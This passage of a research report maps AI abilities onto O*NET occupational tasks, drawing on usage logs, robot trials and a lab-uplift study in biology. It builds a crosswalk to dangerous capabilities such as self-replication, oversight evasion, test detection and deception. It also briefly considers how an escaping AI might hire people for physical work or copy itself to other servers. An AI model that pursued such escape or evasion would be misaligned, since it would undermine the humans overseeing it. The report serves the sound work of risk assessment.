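This selection of users is a serious problem for employment research but matters less for a map of abilities. If Claude writes a working database query for a programmer, it can write that query, however unusual its users are. The selection mainly distorts each task's percentage and which tasks have no records. A researcher therefore has good reason to keep well-supported examples of success from any platform and to ignore how rarely a task appears.

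### Instructions that people write for agents

*Who Delegates to AI?* uses "skills" as evidence of a firmer commitment to delegating than a single chat, which may be idle curiosity. Skills are files of instructions that tell an agent when and how to carry out a recurring task. Someone who writes one has decided what the agent should do and which steps it should follow, and presumably expects to need it again.

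*Who Delegates to AI?* starts with nearly 3.8 million such files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Removing duplicates, very short descriptions, non-English text and files unrelated to work leaves 887,568. The researchers convert each file's description and each O*NET task into numbers, much as Anthropic's software does with conversations, and calculate how similar each description is to each task. A task's score is its average similarity to all the files. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

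Computer programmers score highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041. The occupation scores correlate at 0.56 with the ratings of how feasible it would be to train AI on a task, at 0.47 with a version of the exposure scores from Eloundou's team, and at only 0.26 with use of Claude. The researchers conclude that people build agents mainly for work the technology can do reliably, but can try chatting on anything because it takes little effort. They found similar patterns in a second collection of skills, from the agent company Manus.

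However, the scoring method is a poor way to find individual delegated tasks. Suppose 100 files match a task perfectly, with a similarity of 1, and all the others have a similarity of 0.1. The task's average would be 0.1001, almost the same as the 0.1 it would get if nobody had written an agent for it. The score mostly measures how closely a task resembles the typical shared skill, which may be why it tracks the general ratings so well. It would be more useful for a map to take the closest matches and test whether those agents work, since a published file doesn't show that anyone ran it successfully. The people who share files on GitHub are also mostly technically skilled early adopters.

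### What use and non-use can prove

Regular use is decent evidence that AI is worth using for at least part of a task. Workers who keep using a tool have usually found that it saves them effort or improves the result, even if they have to correct its mistakes. But AI may be doing only part of the work, as when a nurse uses Claude to word a report but still examines the patient.

Non-use is much weaker evidence about what AI can do. In the survey, "record service or repair activities" had an adoption rate of zero. Yet AI mostly gave usable written answers in Mertens and colleagues' repair-work scenarios, so it could probably help with such records. The zero may also be partly due to chance, because the survey reports rates for activities with as few as 20 responses. If 14% of workers used AI for an activity, a group of 20 would still include no users about one time in twenty.

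Rules and the consequences of mistakes keep AI out of some work it could help with. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use it, compared with the 61% their exposure score would predict. The economists suggest that confidential records, standardised procedures and workers' limited technical skills limit AI use in such clerical jobs. AI also can't update a clinic's files without access to them. For a task that comes up once a year, setting up an agent may cost more than doing the work by hand.

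Whether a task is given to AI often depends on the worker. Some people use AI for nearly everything, while others doing the same work don't use it at all. The activity itself explains only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%, and age, education, race and sex account for little of the increase.

Skill at using AI may also affect the results. In Anthropic's March data, people who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 3 points more often on the same tasks. The gap is uncertain because Claude judged which conversations were successful, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it. Still, a conversation may fail more because of how the request was made than because of what the AI cannot do.

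For the June edition, Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely by itself, and linked their answers to their sessions. The answers were systematically higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that Anthropic had recorded. The respondents were heavier users than most, and they were giving their opinions rather than reporting test results, but the gap is a further reason not to treat the recorded tasks as the limit of AI's abilities.

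### The most dangerous tasks leave the fewest records

When office work is missing from records of AI use, the reason is usually cost or habit, but AI companies deliberately try to prevent dangerous work. They forbid customers to use their models to break into other people's computers or build weapons, train the models to refuse such requests, and block many of the remaining attempts. A low count of successful attacks in the logs might mean that the model can't carry them out, that the safeguards work, or that attackers have disguised their requests as ordinary programming.

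People who want to avoid these restrictions can download a model and run it on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. AI developers also see the work done by their own employees' agents, which a public index may not show separately. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August.

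Even without blocking, sampling would miss rare requests. If one conversation in ten million concerned a particular dangerous task, a sample of 1 million would have about a 10% chance of including one. O*NET also has no task statement for copying oneself to a stranger's server, so the software would file such a conversation under the nearest legitimate job, probably in network administration.

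## Physical work and tacit knowledge

Chat logs and most benchmarks cover work that people do on computers. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings, 44% of O*NET's tasks need a body, and there is little evidence so far on whether machines can do them. AI might fail at such a task because it lacks the hands and senses the task requires, or because it lacks know-how that nobody has written down.

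### Two different obstacles

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in 1988, is that many things that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models for robots, gives the example of a computer that beat the world chess champion but needed a person to move its pieces.

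The company offers two explanations. The first is that our ancestors had to grasp and balance things every day but rarely did calculus, so human brains evolved to be very good at physical tasks, and we hardly notice the effort. The second is a shortage of data. The web is full of worked mathematics, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone can already do it and nobody can quite explain how. Recording more physical work would fix a shortage of data, but an advantage built into the brain might last longer.

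The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, know-how that people have not written down and often cannot fully state. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a laboratory safety specialist describes picking up such knowledge "here and there" over nearly three decades. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) applies the term to the small decisions and repairs that scientists make at the bench and leave out of their published methods. The economist David Autor uses the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating work that people cannot describe.

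Physical work and tacit knowledge are separate obstacles, and a task can present one without the other. Sorting recycling by hand takes little specialist knowledge, since the rules for what goes where fit on a poster, but a robot has to grip crushed cans and wet cardboard that vary in shape. Drafting a legal brief requires no physical work if the program can write text directly, but an experienced lawyer may sense which argument will irritate a particular judge without being able to say why.

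Physical skill and tacit knowledge overlap somewhat, because people also can't put into words how they grip a wet box. Physical Intelligence compares it to playing the violin, where even an expert's instructions are only a starting point for practice. But nearly every adult can already grip a box, so an employer doesn't have to teach it. The simplest approach is to count such common hand skills as part of a task's physical difficulty, and to use "tacit knowledge" for what a capable newcomer would still have to pick up on the job. The medical assistant who changes a dressing needs hand skill to handle the gauze and tacit knowledge to notice that a wound looks wrong.

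### What O*NET can flag

O*NET gives some indication of physical difficulty. Of its 52 abilities, 31 are physical, sensory or psychomotor (concerned with controlled movement). Its work context ratings describe the setting, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* uses 21 of them, covering hazards, protective equipment, outdoor and unpleasant conditions, repetition, machine-paced work and workers' freedom to make decisions.

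Some of these ratings give useful hints about how hard a job would be for a robot. Outdoor work usually involves changing light, weather and ground, which make a robot's job harder. Repetitive work at a machine's pace suggests that engineers have already made the workplace predictable, so a robot might do well there even if the job demands a lot of finger dexterity from a person. But the ratings are averages for an occupation and can't show which of its tasks happen outdoors.

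O*NET has no direct measure of unwritten know-how. It records how much education, training and experience an occupation requires, but long training may consist mostly of reading. Its ratings of workers' freedom to make decisions are no better as a measure, because a person can have authority over a decision without knowing how to make it well.

A single task statement can also cover parts that require different abilities. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) gives the example of diagnosing and repairing heating systems, where the diagnosis is mostly reasoning but the repair requires manual work in a cramped, unfamiliar basement. The same statement can also describe different work depending on the context. To "demonstrate techniques to students", a pottery teacher works with clay, while a mathematics teacher writes on a whiteboard.

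To separate the parts of a task, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate each task once for every detailed work activity that O*NET links to it. This turns 18,796 tasks into 23,850 task-activity pairs. Every task has at least one linked activity, so at least 73% of tasks must have exactly one, and the method does not split them. Changing a dressing, for example, remains a single item about applying bandages, with no separate entry for judging the wound.

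### Schaal's index

In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) tries to estimate which tasks can be automated in principle, so that the scores will not go out of date with each new model. Three language models scored about 19,000 O*NET tasks 0, 1 or 2 on each of four factors. On every factor, a 2 means the task looks easier to automate.

| Factor | Reason for a score of 2 | Example scoring 2 | Example scoring 0 |
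|---|---|---|---|
| Performance variance | Trained workers differ greatly in how well they do it | Developing trading strategies | Routine blood draws |
| Data abundance | Many digital examples exist | Debugging software | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound |
| Tacit knowledge | The task needs little of it | Typing paper forms into spreadsheets | Inspecting event facilities |
| Algorithmic gap | The human brain has little advantage | Writing software documentation | Repairing household plumbing |

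Variation in workers' performance serves as a proxy for Moravec's paradox. The reasoning is that evolution has had time to make nearly everyone good at old skills such as grasping, while people differ widely at recent ones such as mathematics. The proxy is loose because workers may also perform alike when a task is easy. For example, two clerks copying numbers will produce much the same result, but a computer can do that task too.

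If *PV*, *DA*, *TK* and *AG* are a task's four scores and *w* is its weight (2 for core tasks, 1 for others), an occupation's exposure is

*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ × ¼(*PV*ᵢ + *DA*ᵢ + *TK*ᵢ + *AG*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ

Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers score highest, while riggers and power-line installers score lowest. Schaal found a correlation of 0.72 with the exposure scores from Eloundou's team and takes this as support for the method. But much of the agreement may come from both scores separating desk work from manual work, as it did for the reinforcement learning index.

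Averaging four factors makes the index hard to use as a map of barriers, because a high average can hide a missing ability even if that ability alone is enough to make AI fail. Suppose the legal brief gets 2 for variance, data and algorithmic gap but 0 for tacit knowledge, while sorting recycling gets 0 for the first three and 2 for tacit knowledge. The brief would average 1.5 and the recycling 0.5. The brief would look highly automatable even though, on these scores, it depends heavily on know-how that a machine might not have.

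The factors also mix up the two obstacles, because the models were instructed to give the lowest algorithmic score both to tasks with a lot of physical handling and to tasks with complex emotional or creative demands. The instructions defined tacit knowledge largely by training and seniority, which would make tax law look tacit even where all the rules are in print. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, successfully scored only about 60% of tasks. Nobody has checked the ratings against people's judgements of the same four factors.

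Schaal's most useful result for a map may be that tacit knowledge scores tend to be high where the other three scores are low. Tasks that need a lot of experience tend to have plenty of data and involve little physical handling. If this pattern holds, physical difficulty and unwritten know-how mostly limit AI in different jobs, and progress on one may not bring progress on the other.

### Three separate barriers

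Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga avoid averaging by rating each item on three separate axes.

| Level | Cognitive complexity | Deployment difficulty | Regulatory restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What to do is obvious | All on a computer | None |
| 1 | A complete manual could exist | Sensing or moving around, without handling objects | Customers expect a human professional |
| 2 | A manual helps, but the worker needs judgement | Handling objects in a workspace built for the task | Professional standards or liability |
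| 3 | Only a specialist can proceed | Handling objects in a changing setting | A law limits the act to licensed people |
| 4 | The worker creates methods that others will use | Sensing, moving and handling at once, with no time to pause | Only a person can do it by definition, as with sworn testimony |

Sorting recycling is at level 1 for complexity and level 3 for deployment difficulty, while drafting a legal brief is at levels 3 and 0. Raters separate the top two levels of deployment difficulty by asking whether the worker could pause for five seconds without consequence.

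Three language models rated every item. When they disagreed, each received the others' reasoning and rated the item again. In a test on 420 tasks, separate runs of the whole process gave the same deployment level 89% of the time and the same complexity level 86% of the time. The researchers then weighted the items by employment and estimated working time.

By this measure, 48.9% of US labour time goes to purely digital work, 14.8% to sensing or moving around, 16.2% to handling objects in engineered settings, 19.5% to handling objects in changing settings, and 0.6% to work that allows no pause. Digital work of up to level 2 complexity accounts for 44.7% of labour time, or 40.2% if items with professional or legal restrictions are excluded.

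Like Eloundou's team, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga asked whether AI could cut a worker's time by at least half, so their headline result of 40.2% is not the share of work AI can already do alone. In their abstract, they describe the 40.2% as within AI's current reach, but in their timeline they put it about a year away and give 16.2% for the present. They also count a task as free of legal barriers if a licensed professional may use AI to help with it, even if the law would forbid AI to do it alone.

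The 44.7% figure is more relevant to warning of loss of control because it leaves out professional and legal restrictions. The division by deployment difficulty is even more useful because it identifies tasks for which AI mainly lacks a body. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also found that one rule, "does this need any contact with the physical world?", reproduces 81% of GPT-4's 2023 decisions about whether a task was exposed. Adding complexity or regulation to the rule did not improve it.

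### How robots do on unfamiliar tasks

A deployment rating is still a guess about which tasks are difficult for machines, so it needs checking against trials. *Where Autonomy Works*, an Epoch AI review by Rivière and Denain (2026), covers robots' performance on 14 tasks. Robots that navigate were already in commercial use, as were robots that pick varied items in warehouses with reliability above 99%. Most other handling of objects was still confined to laboratories. No robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC case, a task similar to some of the maintenance that AI's own computers need.

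Navigation is easier than handling objects because small errors rarely matter. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouses are also easier because their surroundings are stable and their owners can arrange them around the robot. Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that the robot didn't train on. They advise readers not to assume transfer unless a demonstration shows it.

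Later trials support that advice. In this field, a "policy" is the trained software that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

| Trial | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid control (LocoManiLab) | 80.2% | 25.2% on new tasks |
| Simulated handling (X2Real) | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| Common-sense handling (MolmoSpaces-CommonSense) | Not tested | Below 30% on every task |
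| Household work (Figure) | Not given | 56% in 30 new homes |

The 80.2% and 25.2% in *LocoManiLab* (2026) are the results of the policy that did best on new tasks, out of twelve policies. *X2Real* (2026) tested four policies on tabletop tasks, and the one in the table is the researchers' own. The four policies often made some progress on plugging in a charger or driving a screw but almost never finished. Partial progress may be an early sign of improvement, but these tasks are useful only when completed.

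*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested robot policies on tasks that require some understanding of everyday objects and that they had not been trained on. Success rates fell below 20% when something partly hid or covered the object, and to zero when the object was inside a container. Policies with quite different designs failed in similar ways. For example, none could use what they had seen earlier, so one improvement to memory might help all of them at once.

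The household result is much better. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot maker Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in homes that were new to them. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The success rate was 56%, but only 9% without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. These are the company's own results for three kinds of chore, and a robot that fails 44% of the time would still need someone at home to finish the job.

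The changes that make robots fail are often ones a person would barely notice. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) mentions the camera's position, the height of the table and the wording of the instruction. These factors can combine in so many ways that a short demonstration covers very few of the situations a robot will meet. The researchers ran more than 700 real-world trials for each of just three tasks.

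Developers usually work around the problem by training a general model further for each job. Physical Intelligence did this for everyday tasks such as using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a sock inside out, mostly with less than nine hours of new data per task. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average, while a model without the company's earlier robot training never succeeded. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service in which customers upload data and adapt the model to their own application.

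Humanoid robots do best when the job hardly varies. Rivière and Denain describe an hour-long demonstration in which Figure's robot sorted parcels with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Running 20 hours a day, it would do about as much as a worker does in five hours, which is less than one eight-hour shift. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that Agility Robotics' Digit has a 98% success rate at Amazon, and that about 16,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025.

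A map that gave each physical task a single success rate would overstate or understate what machines can do. The battery robot can insert a flexible connector in one factory, which is real automation, but that doesn't show it could do the same in an unfamiliar server room. The map should record results for the two settings separately and note whether anyone had to reset the scene between attempts.

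### Driverless cars as a measured case

Driving is the physical task with the best evidence of automation outside factories and warehouses. Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. They now give more than half a million rides a week.

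Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued city rides. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

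The crash figures show how well the cars handle ordinary traffic, which makes up almost all of the miles. The freeway ban is evidence about a rarer situation, a closure in which a driver had to work out what the police and road workers wanted. Human drivers do this from experience without much thought, and a task statement about carrying passengers would not mention it. A map of AI's abilities should list this task as "automated on city streets, suspended on freeways since November 2026".

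The safety record of self-driving cars doesn't show that AI can do other physical work. A car steers and brakes but doesn't pick anything up, and it moves on roads with lanes, signs and rules, so driving is closer to the navigation tasks in Rivière and Denain's review than to changing a wound dressing. A ban on self-driving cars doesn't show a lack of ability in the usual sense either, because regulators want a car to be right almost every time when its mistakes can kill bystanders.

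### Whether AI can lend novices its knowledge

AI can affect the physical world by telling people what to do, as well as by controlling robots. Laboratory biology is a good test of this because it requires careful manual work and has a reputation for depending on unwritten know-how. It also matters for safety because some of the same skills could help a person cause great harm.

AI is already very good at biology tasks that don't require physical work. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. AI alone often did better than the novices using it.

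The hands-on trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave a very different result. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and no human teachers. Staff who graded the work didn't know which group it came from. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer.

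| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells alive and growing to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the AI group had higher completion at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful handling looks like.

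So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The result also depends on how people used the models. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture, although heavier users did no better on the cell task.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that AI's inability to supply hand skills only partly explained why it hadn't helped. One of the tasks began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step, of whom 12 (21%) went on to complete the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work, which raises the success rate to 12 of 29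 (41%).

The models had often given bad advice, so wrong answers caused part of what looked like a lack of hand skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore show a larger benefit, although the 29 may have been more able than the others to begin with. The hands-on barrier looks smaller than it did at first, but it remains, since 17 of the 29 still failed after getting the plan right.

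The cell task also casts doubt on the idea that know-how passes only from teacher to pupil. The researchers had expected the task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices succeeded with only the internet for help. But the trial supplied a stocked laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so it doesn't show that any of the novices could have set up a laboratory or carried out a whole project.

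### Is unwritten know-how a lasting barrier?

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from working beside experienced people and depends on muscle and sense memory, which a model can't get by reading the internet. This is a good argument about models that learn only from text, because more text of the same kind won't supply knowledge that was never in the text.

Polanyi's paradox was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write every rule themselves. A model that learns from examples needs a record of people doing the task, but nobody has to state the rules. Language models learned to write natural prose this way, although no linguist could have given them complete instructions. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information technology had already partly eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge, and the popularity of YouTube in the trial fits this.

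Robotics companies are now making such records on a large scale. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* that Generalist raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99% with a model based on more than 500,000 hours of physical data. Its next model can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. That is too short to teach a robot how to grip, so the demonstration mainly shows which of the robot's existing skills to use. Figure's rise from 9% to 56% also came from recordings.

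There are many recordings of people folding towels but few of rare repairs. Video also captures little of some know-how, such as how much resistance a technician feels before a thread strips. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga argue that AI has an advantage in diagnosis because it can learn from millions of cases, while a doctor sees a few thousand patients in a career. That argument is persuasive when the records include what the doctor noticed, but much less so when the doctor didn't type all of it in.

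Trial and error can fill some of these gaps. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learned to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. Practice raised its success from 8 to 17 out of 25 under unfamiliar conditions, and from 24 to 25 out of 25 under familiar ones. This works well when a failure does no more harm than dropping a carrot. It would be a slow and expensive way to learn surgery or how to restart a power station.

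The third way around the barrier is for AI to direct a person. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* reports that one of its authors diagnosed and repaired household plumbing by showing photographs to Claude. Claude supplied the plumber's knowledge while the author did the physical work, so neither obstacle mattered much. In a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 propose changes to a laboratory method and revise them over several rounds of experiments, which made the method 79 times as efficient. The people involved were professionals, who can spot a bad suggestion more easily than novices can.

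Robots can benefit from better instructions too. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can…* describes an early experiment with an air fryer in which the robot's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent half an hour improving their explanation of the task. The model still couldn't carry out a long job from a single command such as "make me some toast", but an AI system that explains tasks well might provide the missing steps.

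On balance, the evidence suggests that tacit knowledge delays AI but does not stop it permanently. AI overcomes the delay fastest on tasks that people do often and can record easily, and where failed attempts do little harm. Nobody has shown that it can do so at a similar speed for rare work on unfamiliar equipment, where failures have serious consequences. The dispute over how soon AI could run chip factories without people is partly about how soon it could do that kind of work.

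The physical-work barrier protects human control against some ways of losing it better than others. An escaping AI system could hire people for physical work, so a robot's failure on a task is only weak reassurance against escape. A self-sufficient AI, meaning one with enough physical infrastructure to keep running and copying itself without any humans, would eventually have to do that work without people. For the risk of self-sufficient AI, failures at unfamiliar repairs are therefore among the more reassuring entries on the map.

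As people gradually come to over-rely on AI, they can lose know-how that was never written down. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people who used AI could produce correct work without understanding it. If a firm's experienced staff retire and their successors have learned the job this way, the successors will have no manual from which to learn what they missed. It would therefore help to mark the tasks that only the people still doing them know how to do, because those would be the hardest to take back from AI.

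## Matching occupational tasks to dangerous capabilities

Ratings, tests, usage records and robot trials provide evidence about ordinary work. Researchers can use this evidence to judge how close AI is to escaping human control only if they know which tasks need the same abilities as an escape. That requires a crosswalk between O*NET's entries and the dangerous capabilities that safety researchers have listed. Some of these capabilities have close counterparts in O*NET because employers pay people to use them, but others have none because no human worker could use them or would need to.

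### Two lists of dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities. Five are ways to attack or influence people: cyber-offence (hacking), deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and acquiring weapons. The other four are long-term planning, AI development, situational awareness, and self-proliferation, in which a system escapes and runs copies of itself elsewhere. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes, covers both the danger that people might misuse a powerful model and the danger that the model might do harm on its own.

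The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has a list of seven capabilities that concerns only loss of control.

| Capability (2026) | What the AI system can do | Closest capability in the 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Make plans and carry them out despite obstacles | Long-horizon planning |
| Deception | Systematically create false beliefs in others | Deception |
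| Theory of mind | Infer and predict what people believe and want | Parts of deception and political strategy |
| Situational awareness | Use information about itself and its setting, such as whether it is in a test | Situational awareness |
| Oversight evasion | Get around or disable monitoring | Part of self-proliferation |
| Persuasion | Convince people to believe or do something | Persuasion and manipulation |
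| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Create and maintain copies or variants of itself | Self-proliferation |

The 2026 list has no entry for cyber-offence, political strategy, weapons acquisition or AI development. However, Bengio and colleagues write elsewhere that a system could use offensive abilities to stop people from regaining control, and that automated AI research could speed up a loss of control. They call their list non-exhaustive and say experts disagree about which combination of capabilities, at what level, would be enough for a loss of control.

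Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although these may matter too. Renting a server and paying the bill take only ordinary office skills, but an AI system that couldn't do them would have trouble running without its developer. Researchers who base a crosswalk on either list therefore have to add the ordinary tasks involved in an escape separately.

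### Close, partial and missing counterparts

The table gives one possible crosswalk. The grades in the last column are judgements based on the wording of the entries.

| Capability | Closest O*NET entry | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Task: "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests" | Close |
| AI development | Task: "Apply theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology" | Close in subject, but vague |
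| Persuasion | Work activity: Selling or Influencing Others | Close |
| Long-horizon planning | Work activity: Developing Objectives and Strategies | Close |
| Agentic capabilities | The same activity | Partial |
| Deception | Task: "Perform undercover assignments and maintain surveillance" | Partial |
| Theory of mind | Skill: Social Perceptiveness | Partial |
| Political strategy | Skill: Negotiation | Partial |
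| Situational awareness | None | Empty |
| Oversight evasion | None | Empty |
| Autonomous replication | None for the whole | Empty |

(Weapons acquisition is missing because it would draw on many laboratory, engineering and purchasing jobs at once, and no single entry comes close.)

Cyber-offence matches an existing occupation most closely because companies hire people to attack their own systems. O*NET lists 22 tasks for *Penetration Testers*, but only about four consist mainly of breaking in or building tests that do so. The others include updating company policies and checking whether heat or vandals could damage the servers. The task rated most important, at 96 out of 100, is documenting the findings. If all tasks count equally, an AI system that could do only the four attacking tasks would have automated 18% of the job, while one that could do everything except attack would have automated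 82%. The less dangerous system would get the higher score for the occupation, so a safety map should use the individual tasks.

The 2023 description of cyber-offence includes avoiding detection during an attack and planting subtle bugs in code, but neither appears in the testers' task list, even among the four attacking tasks.

O*NET has an occupation that matches AI development, but no task that matches it well. It lists PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are software for building AI models, among the tools used by *Computer and Information Research Scientists*. Yet none of the occupation's 15 tasks mentions training or testing a model, and several concern budgets and staffing. The nearest task is about applying expertise to new technology, and Eloundou and colleagues used it in 2023 as an example of work a chatbot could do in half the time. Because AI already seemed able to speed up this task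 in 2023, tracking it would give little warning that AI is taking over AI research. A useful warning would need a more detailed task list.

Persuasion appears in O*NET as an activity and as a skill. In O*NET, the activity "Selling or Influencing Others" has an importance of 99 for advertising sales agents (*Advertising Sales Agents*) and 78 for fundraisers. The skill is important in 329 of 894 occupations, according to *Persuasion* on Singulariki, a third-party site that displays O*NET's data. Unlike task statements, the skill has a difficulty scale. In O*NET's *Persuasion*, soliciting donations for a charity is at level 28, convincing a supervisor to buy office equipment at 57, and changing a jury's opinion in a complex case at 85.

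Researchers could use that scale to record how far AI has progressed. But all of its examples involve legitimate persuasion, whereas the 2023 list includes getting people to believe falsehoods and act unethically.

Long-range planning is also easy to find. Singulariki's *Develop program goals or plans* includes a task in which traffic technicians draw up long-range strategies for adequate parking. A parking plan may run for years, but it rarely has to succeed against an opponent trying to shut down the planner. Other people may also carry out the plan, so the activity only partially matches agentic capabilities.

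Undercover work requires deception, and it appears in an O*NET task statement for *Detectives and Criminal Investigators*. The same statement also covers surveillance and the monitoring of authorised wiretaps. An AI system might search recorded calls very well but be unable to keep up a false identity, so a researcher would have to split the statement before testing AI systems on it.

The entry closest to theory of mind is the skill that O*NET's *Soft Skills Custom List* describes as being aware of others' reactions and understanding them. O*NET rates how much each job needs this skill, but the rating doesn't specify a task that would show whether an AI system has it.

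Three of the seven capabilities in the 2026 list have no counterpart in O*NET. Workers can't copy themselves, so there is no task for self-replication, although parts of it, such as installing software on a server, are normal computing work. No employer pays people to work out whether their job is a test. A shop assistant may guess that a customer is a mystery shopper, but guessing isn't part of the job. Some workers evade oversight, but O*NET describes what employers want done, so it includes checking that people follow the rules but not evading those checks.

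AI could therefore automate every task in O*NET without anyone learning whether it can do these three things. It could also become able to do all three while most O*NET tasks still need people.

### A risk score for computing tasks

In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues had six language models score 609 O*NET tasks from 27 computing occupations on risk and reward, each from 0 to 5. The frontier is "doubly jagged" because AI's abilities and its risks both vary from task to task. Reward is the time or money an expert would save by working with a language model, after allowing for the effort of checking its work. Risk is the extra harm that could result, compared with the expert working alone.

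Risk varied more across occupations (1.50 to 4.16) than reward did (2.70 to 4.13). The risks outweighed the rewards for information security engineers but were much smaller than the rewards for web developers. About three-quarters of the 74 high-risk tasks involved protecting systems or testing them for weaknesses.

Six human experts agreed with 93% of the risk scores they checked and 97% of the reward scores. But they saw the models' scores and a summary of the reasons before answering, which probably made them more likely to agree.

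Risk in this study differs from dangerous capability, and for some tasks one falls as the other rises. The models gave a high risk score to monitoring networks for intrusions, partly because AI might judge wrongly and a missed intrusion could do severe harm. As AI improves at the task, this part of the risk falls, but the same knowledge becomes more useful to an attacker. Chawla and colleagues distinguish harm caused by AI's mistakes from harm caused by attack or misuse, which they expect to persist or grow.

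The misuse label alone doesn't do much to narrow down the tasks for a safety map, because all 74 high-risk tasks have it and so do 77% of the 461 medium-risk tasks. Chawla and colleagues call for mappings from occupational tasks to measures of AI's capabilities and risks, which a fuller version of the crosswalk would provide.

### What standard question sets leave out

Existing benchmarks might cover the capabilities that O*NET lacks. The European Union's code of practice lists 13 model capabilities that could contribute to large-scale risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts how many questions in six widely known benchmarks test each capability. The benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, most of them from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all the questions after its labels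 agreed well with those of human experts in a trial on 597 of them.

| Capability in the EU code (selection) | Questions |
|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning and forecasting | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

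The researchers count 844 questions, or 0.4%, as relevant to loss of control. Of these, 813 concern misalignment with human values, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Only 31 concern other aspects of loss of control.

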